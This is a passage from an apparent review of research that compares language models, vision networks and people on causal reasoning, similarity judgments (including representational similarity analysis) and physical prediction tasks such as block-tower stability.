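Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave the eleven questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro. They put the background story and one question into each prompt and asked for only a number. All four systems rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present, but their answers to the harder questions differed. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini instead rated a cause as more likely when the other was present, and their Markov violations were larger than the students'. Claude came closest to treating the causes as independent, while GPT-4o treated each as slightly less likely when the other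 was present.

The language models' answers also seemed to reflect prior knowledge of the subject matter. When Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal graph to each set of answers, the strengths of the two causes differed by an average of 0.12 for the students but by at least 0.45 for every language model. Nothing in the stories suggested that one cause was stronger than the other, so the difference in the models' answers probably came from training text about economics, weather and society.

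*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) extended the comparison that December. Of its 30 systems, 27 explained away, 24 of them more strongly than people. Eight committed Markov violations, defined as differences above 0.05, when they had to answer directly. OpenAI's o3 showed textbook behaviour on both measures. The 30 seem to include GPT-5 models at several verbosity and reasoning-effort settings, which would mean fewer than 30 separate systems.

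Dettki also asked the systems to think step by step before giving a number (chain-of-thought prompting). This mostly helped the systems that had done badly. The correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and people's rose from about 0.34 to 0.845, roughly what Gemini 2.5 Pro reached without the prompting. Some systems that had done well, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, explained away slightly less when they reasoned first, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's Markov violations got worse.

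These studies left open whether the systems were using the graph or their knowledge of the topics. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, therefore tested more than 20 language models on varied content. They replaced the variable names with random strings in half of the conditions, so that a system might read that high u8jzPde0Ig causes weak epfJBd0Kh8. They also added irrelevant text in half of the conditions, either filler Latin or a sentence from one of the other stories. They tested each combination with both direct and chain-of-thought prompting, for a total of eight conditions.

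Most systems still explained away more strongly than the students and treated the causes as independent. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many systems and made Markov violations more common, though still less common than in people. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away. The effect of the changes varied widely across systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers shifted a great deal when it answered directly, but much less when it reasoned step by step.

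The random names make it unlikely that the more stable systems were relying on facts about interest rates or religion. Those systems may still have learned the pattern of explaining away from written explanations, because it is a standard textbook topic. The results don't show that these systems are steadier than people, since nobody tested people with the random names or the irrelevant text.

### Correct answers and human answers

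In the gate task, a slightly noisy simulation matched people better than exact physics did. The gap between answering correctly and answering as people do is wider here, because most recent systems come closer to the textbook pattern than people do. The students partly failed by the standard of correct answers. o3 would fail a test that required making the same mistakes as the students, and some weaker systems would do better on it.

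Overall correlation doesn't settle which standard to use. In the first comparison, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro shared the human tendency to assume that the causes occur together, yet their answers correlated least with people's (0.46 and 0.37, compared with 0.63 for Claude and GPT-4o). Later systems reached about 0.85 without sharing that tendency. Most of the eleven questions involve large, easy differences, such as whether the effect occurred, and these can dominate a correlation. To find out whether a system makes human errors, a researcher has to look at the few questions where people make them.

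It is also hard to say how wrong people are. If each cause has a strength of 0.5 and the background rate is 0.4, belief in one cause is 0.64 when the other is absent and 0.55 when it is present, so explaining away is only 0.09, the same as the students'. Someone who thinks socio-economic mobility has many causes besides the two in the story could therefore be right to explain away very little. Dettki and colleagues measure this outlook by subtracting the fitted background rate from the average fitted strength, which gives 0.7 in the plates example and 0.1 in this one. Most language models scored higher than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to the maximum of 1. The prompts didn't say whether to ignore unmentioned causes, so either reading is defensible, though the students' reading is probably wiser in a real society.

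No choice of strengths or background rate can produce the students' Markov violations, because the causes in this graph are independent whatever the numbers are. The students' assumptions about those numbers also seem to account for only part of their weak explaining away. The average values that the first study fitted to their answers imply explaining away of roughly 0.18, about twice what they showed, though this estimate is rough because it uses averages over many people.

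The correct answers also don't show that a system has a probabilistic model. If strengths are 1 and the background rate is 0, the noisy-OR becomes an ordinary "or". When the effect is present and one cause is absent, the other cause must be present. When the effect and one cause are both present, the other cause has its starting probability of 0.5. A system could get this right by eliminating possibilities, without weighing any probabilities. Such a procedure would produce near-maximal scores like those of the Gemini 2.5 models.

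There is better evidence that the answers are consistent with one another. Dettki predicted the answer to each of the eleven questions using a noisy-OR graph fitted to the other ten. The predictions accounted for up to 99% of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and about 94% of the variation in people's. But the graph can't produce the Markov violations in people's answers, so a high score doesn't rule out a clear departure from the graph.

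A more demanding test would state the probabilities and then change them. If the background rate for the plates rises from 0.1 to 0.4, explaining away should fall from 0.35 to 0.16, and the other answers should shift to match. A bigger change is to make the causes work only together, so that the plates break with probability 0.8 if the child and the cat both disturb the table, and otherwise only at the background rate. The cat's jump should then raise belief in a bump from 0.5 to 0.89. A system that had merely learned to lower its rating for the other cause would lower it here too. These tests show whether a system can use a causal graph. Errors it shares with people are better evidence of whether it reaches its answers as they do.

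### A network that learns the graph from cases

In all of these experiments, researchers state the graph in words. People often have to work it out from experience instead, and a network can do this too. In the preprint *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment*, Triplett and Kay (2026) trained recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back into each other so that the network's state carries over from one moment to the next. The network receives a stream of observations in which variables A, B and C switch on and off. A hidden causal graph generates the stream by the noisy-OR rule. Throughout the stream, the network also receives one question, such as "does A cause B?", and has to output whether that arrow exists.

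Triplett and Kay asked only one question about each training stream. The trained networks answered 95% of questions about new streams correctly. Triplett and Kay then asked all six possible questions in turn about a single stream, and the answers together recovered the underlying graph.

A network might infer the graph from how often each variable is active. With the rates from the plates example, a variable without causes is active 10% of the time and an effect of that variable about 17% of the time, which hints at the direction of the arrow. To test this, the researchers shifted each variable's activity in time by a different amount. The shifts kept each variable's rate the same but destroyed the links between variables, and the networks no longer recovered the graph. The networks' answers also differed from a simple table of correlations.

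When C causes both A and B, A and B tend to occur together although neither causes the other. The networks usually answered correctly that A doesn't cause B. When the researchers shifted only C's activity, accuracy fell sharply, often because the networks now answered that A did cause B. The networks must therefore have been using C to account for the link between A and B, even though the question didn't mention C.

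When A causes B and B causes C, the networks often made the systematic error of identifying A as a direct cause of C. One example network's accuracy on this question was at chance. People show a similar bias in some conditions.

Triplett and Kay also looked at how the networks store an answer. For each question, they found a row of nearly stable states running from "false" to "true". When the question is whether A causes B, seeing A without B pushes the network toward "false", and seeing both together usually pushes it toward "true". When the question is whether A causes C, seeing A and C together counts in favour instead of against, although the connection weights are the same. The rows for questions about the same cause lie close together, which makes sense because seeing A alone is evidence against both "A causes B" and "A causes C".

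These networks may not represent the whole graph at once. The question is present from the start and affects how the network processes every observation, so the six answers come from six separate runs, and no single state has to contain all six arrows. A network could have learned six related procedures that share weights and each take the third variable into account. The answers do fit one graph, but that is weaker than having one representation that can be used to answer questions not given in advance. In a stricter test, the network would receive the observations first and the question only at the end.

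The networks also handled only two to four variables, and the data always followed the noisy-OR rule, which leaves clues to direction that other rules might not. Predicting what would happen if someone switched a variable on by hand is one of the main uses of a causal graph, but the networks judged only whether arrows exist. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) got further on this in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on causal systems in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. The network answered counterfactual questions about systems for which it had seen the results of interventions but no examples of counterfactual reasoning.

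### "Cause" and "enable"

Johnson-Laird's theory suggests a causal test that involves no probabilities. *Naive causality* (Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird, 2001) proposes that people understand a causal claim as a set of possibilities, and that "cause" and "allow" correspond to different sets. *Causal reasoning with mental models* (Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird, 2014) illustrates this with tannery runoff that contaminates a town's water.

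| Situation | "Runoff causes contamination" | "Runoff allows contamination" |
|---|---|---|
| Runoff and contamination | Possible | Possible |
| Runoff, no contamination | Ruled out | Possible |
| No runoff, contamination | Possible | Ruled out |
| Neither | Possible | Possible |

Strictly, "allows" rules out nothing, but listeners normally take it to imply that contamination needs the runoff. "Causes" also has a stronger reading, on which the runoff is the only way for contamination to happen. According to the theory, people first form the same quick model for both verbs, containing only runoff with contamination and a vague sense that there are other cases. They should therefore confuse the verbs when they answer quickly and tell them apart when they spell out the possibilities.

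Several experiments support the distinction. People read that eating protein will cause a woman to gain weight and that she will eat protein, and most concluded that she would gain weight. When "allow" replaced "cause", most did not. In another experiment, 20 people read short scenarios, such as one about poor flowers, sunlight and a new fertilizer. In one version, the flowers grow remarkably well if they get the fertilizer in good sunlight, but without good sunlight they don't grow well even with the fertilizer. Sunlight is then the enabling condition and the fertilizer is the cause, since the text leaves open that the flowers might grow well in sunlight alone. In the other version, sunlight and fertilizer swap roles. Participants correctly identified the cause and the enabling condition 85% of the time, although neither version used those words. People also chose different evidence to refute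 the two kinds of claim, and were more likely to cite someone who lost weight without following a diet as evidence against "the diet allows weight loss" than against "the diet causes weight loss".

A causal graph with probabilities can express this difference. It can give the effect a probability of 1 when a cause is present and a probability of 0 when an enabling condition is absent, which rules out exactly the cells in the table. Khemlani and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that such graphs can't express the difference because a cause and an enabling condition both make the effect more likely. But the graph doesn't explain why the two verbs require different probabilities, which Johnson-Laird's theory does.

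Khemlani and colleagues also hold that everyday causal claims are deterministic, so a single case of runoff without contamination would refute the claim that runoff causes contamination. The students in the collider experiment seem to contradict this, because they allowed for causes that fail. But Khemlani and colleagues argue that general statements such as "cars cause accidents" tolerate exceptions, just as "cars have radios" does, and the collider stories used general statements. If this argument is right, the language models with near-maximal strengths were reading those statements more strictly than people normally do.

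The experiments would be easy to give to a language model. A system might have learned only that "cause" goes with "yes" and "allow" goes with "perhaps", so the test needs questions that this association would get wrong. If eating protein *allows* weight gain and the woman doesn't eat protein, then on the usual reading she won't gain weight. If eating protein *causes* weight gain, that conclusion doesn't follow, because she might gain weight for another reason. Experimenters could also use random names, describe the possibilities without either verb as in the flower experiment, and ask the system which single observation would refute each claim. If the system bases its answers on one set of possibilities, they should all agree with the same column of the table. Comparing direct answers with step-by-step ones would show whether the system distinguishes the verbs better when it can list the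 cases, as the theory says people do.

One of the theory's own problems shows why answers must be scored carefully. People read that one of two claims is true and the other false: marrying Evelyn will cause Vivien to relax, or *not* marrying Evelyn will cause Vivien to relax. They also read that Vivien will marry Evelyn. Most concluded that Vivien will relax, and the rest said that it was impossible to know. Nobody gave the answer that is correct according to the theory, which is that Vivien won't relax. That answer assumes that a false causal claim means the cause occurs without its effect. In ordinary speech, though, "not marrying Evelyn will cause Vivien to relax" could be false even if Vivien does marry Evelyn, because staying single wouldn't have helped. The claim about marrying could then be true, and Vivien might relax. On that reading "impossible to know" is correct, so an experimenter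 who marked it wrong would be testing whether the system uses the theory's definition of a false causal claim.

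## Similarity rating

Psychologists combine many similarity judgments into a map of how people represent a set of things. Researchers can make the same kind of map from a network's answers or activations and compare it with the human one.

### Collecting the judgments

The most direct way to measure how similar two items seem to people is to ask them for a numerical rating. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) had people rate pairs of photographs from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). This method requires many ratings because *n* items form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Peterson et al. used six sets of 120 photographs, each with 7,140 pairs, and collected ten ratings for every pair, or 428,400 in all.

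In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one that least belongs. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The two items left are the pair the person finds most alike, so people can judge similarity without deciding what a rating such as 7 out of 10 means. The similarity of two items is the share of trials in which people keep them together, averaged over different third items. The drawback is that 1,854 objects form more than a billion possible triplets, so researchers collect only a small sample.

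A third method is to have people arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones lie close together. Placing one picture sets its distance from all the others at once, which saves time. But a flat screen can't show every pattern of similarity. For example, people can't place four pictures so that each is equally far from the other three.

All three methods face an objection from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he argued that calling two things similar is largely uninformative unless we specify in what respect. At an airport check-in, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them. The psychologist Amos Tversky added in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that the direction of the comparison can matter. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than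 China was to North Korea. A map that represents similarity as distance can't show this difference, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

The third item in an odd-one-out trial partly answers Goodman, since it suggests a respect in which to compare the other two. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, went further and added a context image to each triplet. An image network normally turns every picture into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity of two pictures depends only on their embeddings. Born and colleagues trained a small extra component to adjust the comparison to the context image *c*:

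similarity of *i* and *j*, given *c* = *x*ᵢᵀ *A*_c *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the embeddings, and the matrix *A*_c determines how much each of their properties counts. In one example, the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model picked the dog as the odd one out, since the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, it picked the canoe, as people did. Across several image networks, using the context improved accuracy by up to 15%.

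The human data make this result harder to interpret. People had seen a central picture surrounded by eight others and chosen the two most like the central one. Born and colleagues turned these choices into triplets by adding a picture that people had not chosen and treating it as the odd one out. So the canoe may be odd simply because it looks nothing like a deer, and the deer need not have changed how alike the dog and the cart seemed. The formula also can't reproduce Tversky's result, as Born and colleagues acknowledge, because it gives the same similarity in both directions.

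### Asking a network or measuring its activations

A researcher can ask a language model a similarity question in words, as they would a person. They can also present each item separately, record the network's activations at some layer and calculate the distances between them. For an odd-one-out trial, the researcher finds the two items with the closest activations and counts the remaining item as the network's choice. Comparing activations also works for networks that can't answer questions, such as image classifiers.

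The two methods can disagree about the same network. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tried both on 48 objects. The similarities from a model's answers correlated with those from its activations at 0.55 for Llama 3.1, a language model, but only 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also takes images. Qwen2-VL's answers also matched people much better than its activations did (0.70 compared with 0.42), while Llama's answers and activations matched people about equally well (0.51 and 0.49).

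Part of the explanation is where Du and colleagues took the activations. Qwen2-VL's came from the component that first processes images, whereas its answers came from the whole system. More generally, a distance between activations usually counts every unit in a layer, including units that have no influence on the answer. For example, a network might encode the background of a photograph in detail but ignore it when asked about the object.

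Answers can also depend on how the researcher asks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of asking about 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. People listed each item's features, rated how similar pairs were, or chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The researchers turned each set of answers into a map and measured how much of the variation in distances on one map was accounted for by distances on another. The figures for the three pairs of human maps were 96%, 84% and 72%, even though the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other answers came from Americans some years later.

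GPT-3 did the same three tasks. Its feature lists and its choices between words agreed fairly well with people's, but its pair ratings accounted for only 14% to 51% of the variation in the human maps and less than half of the variation in its other maps. The maps should have agreed more closely if one representation had produced all of GPT-3's answers.

GPT-3 is old, so this result is no guide to current systems. The agreement between tasks in humans is also less impressive than it looks, because people's maps mostly separated tools from reptiles and showed little structure within each group. The results of any two tasks that capture this division will agree closely, even if they differ on whether a gecko is more like a toad or a chameleon.

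### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise dissimilarities between the same items. The systems can be a network and a group of people, two networks, or a network and a brain. They don't need to have matching parts, because the comparison uses only how each system relates the items to one another. With a network and a group of people, it works as follows:

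1. Present each item to the network and record the activations at one layer, which gives a list of numbers per item.
2. Calculate a dissimilarity for every pair of items. A common choice is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two lists. It is 0 when the lists have the same pattern and 1 when they are uncorrelated.
3. Put the results in a table with a row and a column for each item. The diagonal is all zeros, and the two halves are mirror images, so only one half is needed.
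4. Make the same table for people from their ratings or choices.
5. Rank the pairs in each table from most to least alike, and correlate the ranks.
6. Compare the result with the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the human data allow.

Suppose the items are a cat, a dog, a plate and a bowl. These are invented ranks for the six pairs, with 1 as the most alike:

| Pair | People | Network | Difference |
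|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Plate and bowl | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog and bowl | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cat and bowl | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cat and plate | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Dog and plate | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The squared differences add up to 20. With *n* pairs, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43

The network and the people both separate animals from dishes perfectly. The correlation between their similarity ratings is low mostly because people rate the dog as similar to the bowl, perhaps because dogs eat from bowls. The correlation alone can't show this, so it helps to look at which pairs cause the disagreement.

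As in the gate task, researchers often estimate the noise ceiling from the agreement between two halves of the human data. If the halves correlate at only 0.5, a network that reaches 0.45 is doing about as well as one could expect.

Kieval (2022) explains in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks* that the choice of dissimilarity measure also affects the result. For example, the activations (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) are identical by correlation, because they have the same pattern and differ only in overall strength, but they are 3.7 apart by straight-line distance. Correlation is the right choice only if the rest of the network also ignores overall strength, and researchers often don't know whether it does.

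### What networks have done

Peterson and colleagues tested image classifiers trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The best classifier, VGG, accounted for 58% of the variation in people's similarity ratings for animals but only 19% for furniture. Maps based on people's ratings had clear clusters and a sensible family tree of animals, which VGG's maps lacked.

The researchers then gave each of the network's features an adjustable weight:

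similarity of *i* and *j* = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ᵢₖ *f*ⱼₖ

where *f*ᵢₖ is the activation of feature *k* for photograph *i*, and *w*ₖ is its weight. With weights fitted to people's ratings, the figures rose to 84% for animals and 67% for furniture, and the clusters and the family tree largely appeared. Some of this improvement came from having the same photographs in different pairs during fitting and testing. When the test used only new photographs, the figures were 74% and 35%. Weights fitted to animals accounted for just 2% of the variation for furniture, although weights fitted to all six sets together doubled the overall figure from 30% to 60%.

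So the classifiers had much of the information that people use but weighted it differently. Since the weights that improved the match came from human ratings, the improvement doesn't show that the networks themselves compared things as people do. The result does fit Goodman's point, because different properties evidently matter when comparing animals than when comparing chairs.

Du and colleagues later ran the largest study of this kind. Earlier researchers had collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments from people, covering 1,854 everyday objects. Du and colleagues gave the same triplets to ChatGPT-3.5, which received the objects' names and descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received photographs. For each system and for people, they then looked for a small set of properties that would explain the choices. Every object gets a score of zero or more on each property, and the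 similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores. The chance that someone keeps *i* and *j* together and leaves out *k* is

P(*k* is the odd one out) = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / (exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ))

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of *i* and *j*. Suppose the similarity is 1.0 for the suit and the car, 0.2 for the suit and the flamingo, and 0.1 for the flamingo and the car. The flamingo is then the odd one out with probability 0.54.

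Sixty-six properties were enough for people and for both systems. The table shows how well these properties predicted choices not used in the fitting; guessing would be right a third of the time. The ceiling reflects how consistently people, or each system, answered repeated triplets.

| | Correct predictions | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 95.4% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 85.9% |
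| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 87.1% |

Many of the systems' properties matched human ones. Of Gemini's 66, 42 correlated above 0.4 with a human property, as did 31 of ChatGPT's. People had separate properties for red, white, black and tubular things, which both systems lacked. The systems had narrower categories than people, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. ChatGPT's lack of colour properties is unsurprising because it received only descriptions. Gemini received the photographs but apparently gave colour little weight.

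Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, looked at finer distinctions, using 360 photographs of rocks. Several vision-language models rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. The researchers converted each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map, rotated and stretched it to fit a map based on human ratings, and compared the two one dimension at a time. GPT-4o's map correlated with the human one at 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for hue (how red or green the rocks were). With ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so GPT-4o's ratings did reflect hue, but eight dimensions were too few to show it clearly.

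They also used the maps to predict how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten categories in a separate experiment. The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout did this better than the map made from people's own ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models capture a cleaner version of human perception. Much of the advantage probably comes from the amount of data, since most pairs had ratings from only one or two people.

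*A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments* collected more than 65,000 odd-one-out judgments about 250 three-second videos of everyday human actions and compared them with over 350 networks. Participants focused on what the people in the videos were doing. Language models given written captions of the videos matched the participants best, ahead of networks that processed the images or the videos themselves. Among properties that people had rated directly, the best predictor of the judgments was "intimacy", meaning how close the relationship between the people in a video seemed.

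These videos are more relevant to mental models than photographs of objects, because viewers have to infer closeness from how people behave. But the people who wrote the captions had already made such inferences. If a caption says that a mother is comforting her child, a language model can place the video near other affectionate scenes without interpreting any behaviour. The ceiling was also low, with one half of the human data accounting for only about 25% of the variation in the other half, partly because each of the roughly 31,000 pairs had only a handful of judgments.

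### Matching tables from different mechanisms

Two systems can have nearly the same dissimilarity table even though they work differently. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two simple systems that process points on a plane. One compares points by the distance between them, and the other by the angle between their directions from the origin.

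Suppose birds lie near the point (1, 3) and bicycles near (3, 1). The two groups are far apart and in different directions from the origin, so both systems treat members of the same group as alike and the two groups as different, and their tables correlate strongly. Now suppose dogs lie near (1, 1) and aeroplanes near (3, 3). The distance system still separates the groups, but the angle system can't, because both lie in the same direction. The correlation drops sharply, although neither system has changed. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a "mimic effect" and argue that it is likely in practice because standard image sets contain categories that differ in many ways at once.

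Even untrained networks can show this kind of agreement. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in almost any network, including one with random weights. On a standard measure closely related to RSA, a trained network and a further-trained version of it scored no higher than two random networks. With a correction for similarity among the inputs, the trained pair scored 0.72 and the random pair 0.43.

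RSA can also miss a real similarity. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that simple features can account for far more of a network's activity than complicated features that matter just as much to its output. In one comparison, two networks applied the same complicated rule to different inputs, but RSA rated each as less similar to the other than to a network that computed only simple features.

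Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an even cleaner case. Four units respond to directions around a circle, and each responds most strongly to its own preferred direction, 90 degrees from the next. Turning all four preferences by the same angle φ makes no difference to what the units can do, since a simple readout can still recover every direction exactly. But if the test items are the four compass directions, the similarity of neighbouring items is

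sin φ × cos φ

This is 0 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees. A researcher comparing the tables could conclude that the two sets of units represent directions differently, although they carry the same information.

The size of a correlation doesn't show whether two systems work in the same way. The same caution applies to claims that separately trained systems are converging on one representation of the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that networks trained on text, images or sound relate the same things in similar ways. In one case, an algorithm matched ten kinds of image to their names using only the similarities within each set. It was right 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Ramidi and Scharp think the shared structure is real but may come from the common human origin of the data, since people both take the photographs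 and write the text.

### Sorting by how things work

Most of these results provide little evidence about mental models, because a good catalogue of features would be enough to produce them. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels for the 66 human properties, including "metallic or artificial", "food-related", "wood-related or brown", "tubular" and "red". A few, such as "weapon-related or danger-related", concern what an object can do, but these too describe single objects. None of these labels describes how parts of a situation affect each other.

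This isn't evidence that people lack mental models. The items were isolated objects, and the analysis represents each one as a list of scores, so it would have produced a catalogue whether or not people had mental models. To test whether similarity judgments draw on a model, experimenters need some items that look alike but work differently, and others that look different but work alike.

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 physics textbook problems by similarity of solution, without solving them on paper. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects involved, putting inclined planes in one pile and springs in another. The PhD students grouped them by the principle needed, so a problem about a spring could go with one about an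 inclined plane if conservation of energy solved both.

Both groups could see the planes and the springs, but they differed in their knowledge of which details affect the solution. This makes sorting by principle much better evidence of a mental model than sorting by category. It still isn't conclusive, especially for a language model. Textbooks tend to use certain phrases in certain chapters, so a model could learn that "find the speed at the bottom" goes with energy conservation the same way it learns that carrots go with cabbages. To rule this out, experimenters would need to write new problems in which the usual phrases go with the wrong principle.

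Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, explains more precisely what it means for different-looking things to be alike. She distinguishes attributes, which belong to a single object, from relations, which connect two or more objects. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they match the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets because in both systems smaller bodies revolve around a larger one. They ignore the sun's attributes, such as being hot and yellow. Gentner also proposed that people prefer to match relations that are themselves connected, for example when one relation causes another, so a single shared relation, such as one thing being bigger than another, makes a poor analogy.

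A causal graph has this kind of connected structure, so a small experiment can combine it with a change of material. The experimenter makes four clips:

- **Billiard chain:** ball A hits ball B, which hits ball C.
- **Billiard common cause:** ball A hits both B and C.
- **Domino chain:** domino A knocks over B, which knocks over C.
- **Domino common cause:** domino A knocks over both B and C.

In Gentner's terms, the two chains match completely, because "A sets off B" and "B sets off C" hold in both. A chain and a common cause match only in part, even if both use billiard balls. A subject who judges by structure should therefore group the two chains together and the two common causes together, while one who judges by surface should group by material. The table gives the dissimilarities for each kind of subject, where 0 means alike and 1 means different.

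| Pair | Same structure | Same surface |
|---|---|---|
| Billiard chain, billiard common cause | 1 | 0 |
| Billiard chain, domino chain | 0 | 1 |
| Billiard chain, domino common cause | 1 | 1 |
| Billiard common cause, domino chain | 1 | 1 |
| Billiard common cause, domino common cause | 0 | 1 |
| Domino chain, domino common cause | 1 | 0 |

The two columns correlate at −0.5, so a network whose table matches one of them can't also match the other. A network that weights structure and surface equally would correlate at 0.5 with both. In the simplest form of the mimic effect, the four clips would show billiard balls in every chain and dominoes in every common cause. The two columns would then be identical, and a network that responded only to the material would get a perfect score for structure.

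Four clips are too few to rule out luck. They can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a network that paired them at random would match the structure one time in three. Adding two more materials, such as electrical switches and people passing on a rumour, would give eight items. These can be divided into equal halves in 35 ways, so a random division would match the structure only one time in 35.

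Visible cues can also reveal the causal structure. In a chain, B moves before C, while in a common cause they may well move together, so a network could sort the clips correctly by whether two things move at once. The experimenter can remove this cue by placing C farther from A in the common-cause clips, so that C also moves after B. The network could then rely on whether B touches C, so in some common-cause clips B should brush against C when C is already moving. The remaining difference is what would have happened without B, since C would have stayed still in the chain but moved anyway in the common cause. The brick clips in the gate task had the same kind of difference.

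The instructions also matter, because a person who understands all four clips perfectly may still sort them by material, as Goodman would expect, if asked only which is the odd one out. A network that does the same hasn't failed, so the experimenter should also ask which clips work in the same way. A network that sorts by material at first but by structure when asked this second question has the structural information and can select it. One that sorts by material both times may lack that information or may have misunderstood the question, which the experimenter can check by asking what would happen to C without B.

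Measuring a network's activations instead of asking for similarity ratings avoids the problem of instructions, but differences in shape, colour and movement between billiard balls and dominoes are likely to account for far more of the network's activity than the causal structure does. The distances between activations could then depend almost entirely on whether a scene shows billiard balls or dominoes, even if the network represents the causal structure and uses it. RSA would then suggest that the structure is missing, whereas a probe trained to tell chains from common causes might detect it.

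## Future prediction

In a prediction task, an experimenter shows the start of an event, then stops it or hides part of it, and the viewer says what comes next. The experimenter can check the prediction by letting the scene run, whereas a similarity rating has no right answer. Many networks learn by predicting, so the task seems to suit them well.

Neural networks often learn to predict only the next small step. A language model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word, and some video networks learn to predict the next frame. Suppose a plate is sliding toward the edge of a table in a film with 30 frames per second. The next frame will be almost identical to the present one, so a network could do well by copying it and shifting the plate slightly. But whether the plate will hit a cat asleep on the floor depends on roughly the next 30 frames. A network can reach those later frames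 by treating each prediction as new input, but its errors may build up. And if its training included thousands of sliding plates, it might predict the outcome from how such scenes usually end, without working through the steps. A test for a mental model should therefore require predicting an outcome many steps ahead, in a kind of scene that was absent from training.

### Simulating block towers

Battaglia and colleagues developed their simulation account largely with towers of blocks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, tested a version of it that starts from pictures of a tower:

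1. Estimate the position of each block from the pictures.
2. Shift each block sideways by a small random amount, to represent the viewer's uncertainty about where it is.
3. Run a physics engine for two simulated seconds, with random pushes at the base during the first.
4. Count the tower as fallen if the height of the top block has changed by more than 20 centimetres.
5. Do this 20 times.

The share of runs in which the tower falls measures how unstable it should look. If it falls in 14 of the 20 runs, the share is 0.7.

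Zhang and colleagues compared this simulation with people and with convolutional networks, which find small patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones. The networks learned from 200,000 pictures of four-block towers, each labelled as stable or unstable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; random guessing would get 50%. The first two columns come from a test with 1,000 four-block towers, and the other three from a separate test that varied the number of blocks.

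| | Stable | Unstable | Three blocks | Four blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.0 | 92.9 | 76.5 | 68.5 | 59.0 |
| Simulation | 40.7 | 99.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| LeNet, a small network | 91.3 | 89.0 | 50.5 | 88.5 | 64.0 |
| AlexNet, already trained to recognise objects | 94.5 | 94.7 | 51.0 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

The 2016 networks were far more accurate than people on towers of four blocks but no better than chance on three, which people found easiest. They had evidently learned something specific to pictures of four-block towers. On five blocks they lost accuracy but still beat people. Narrow training was probably part of the problem. An earlier network from Facebook, trained on towers of two and four blocks, had generalized to three to some extent, and Zhang and colleagues accept that more varied training might help.

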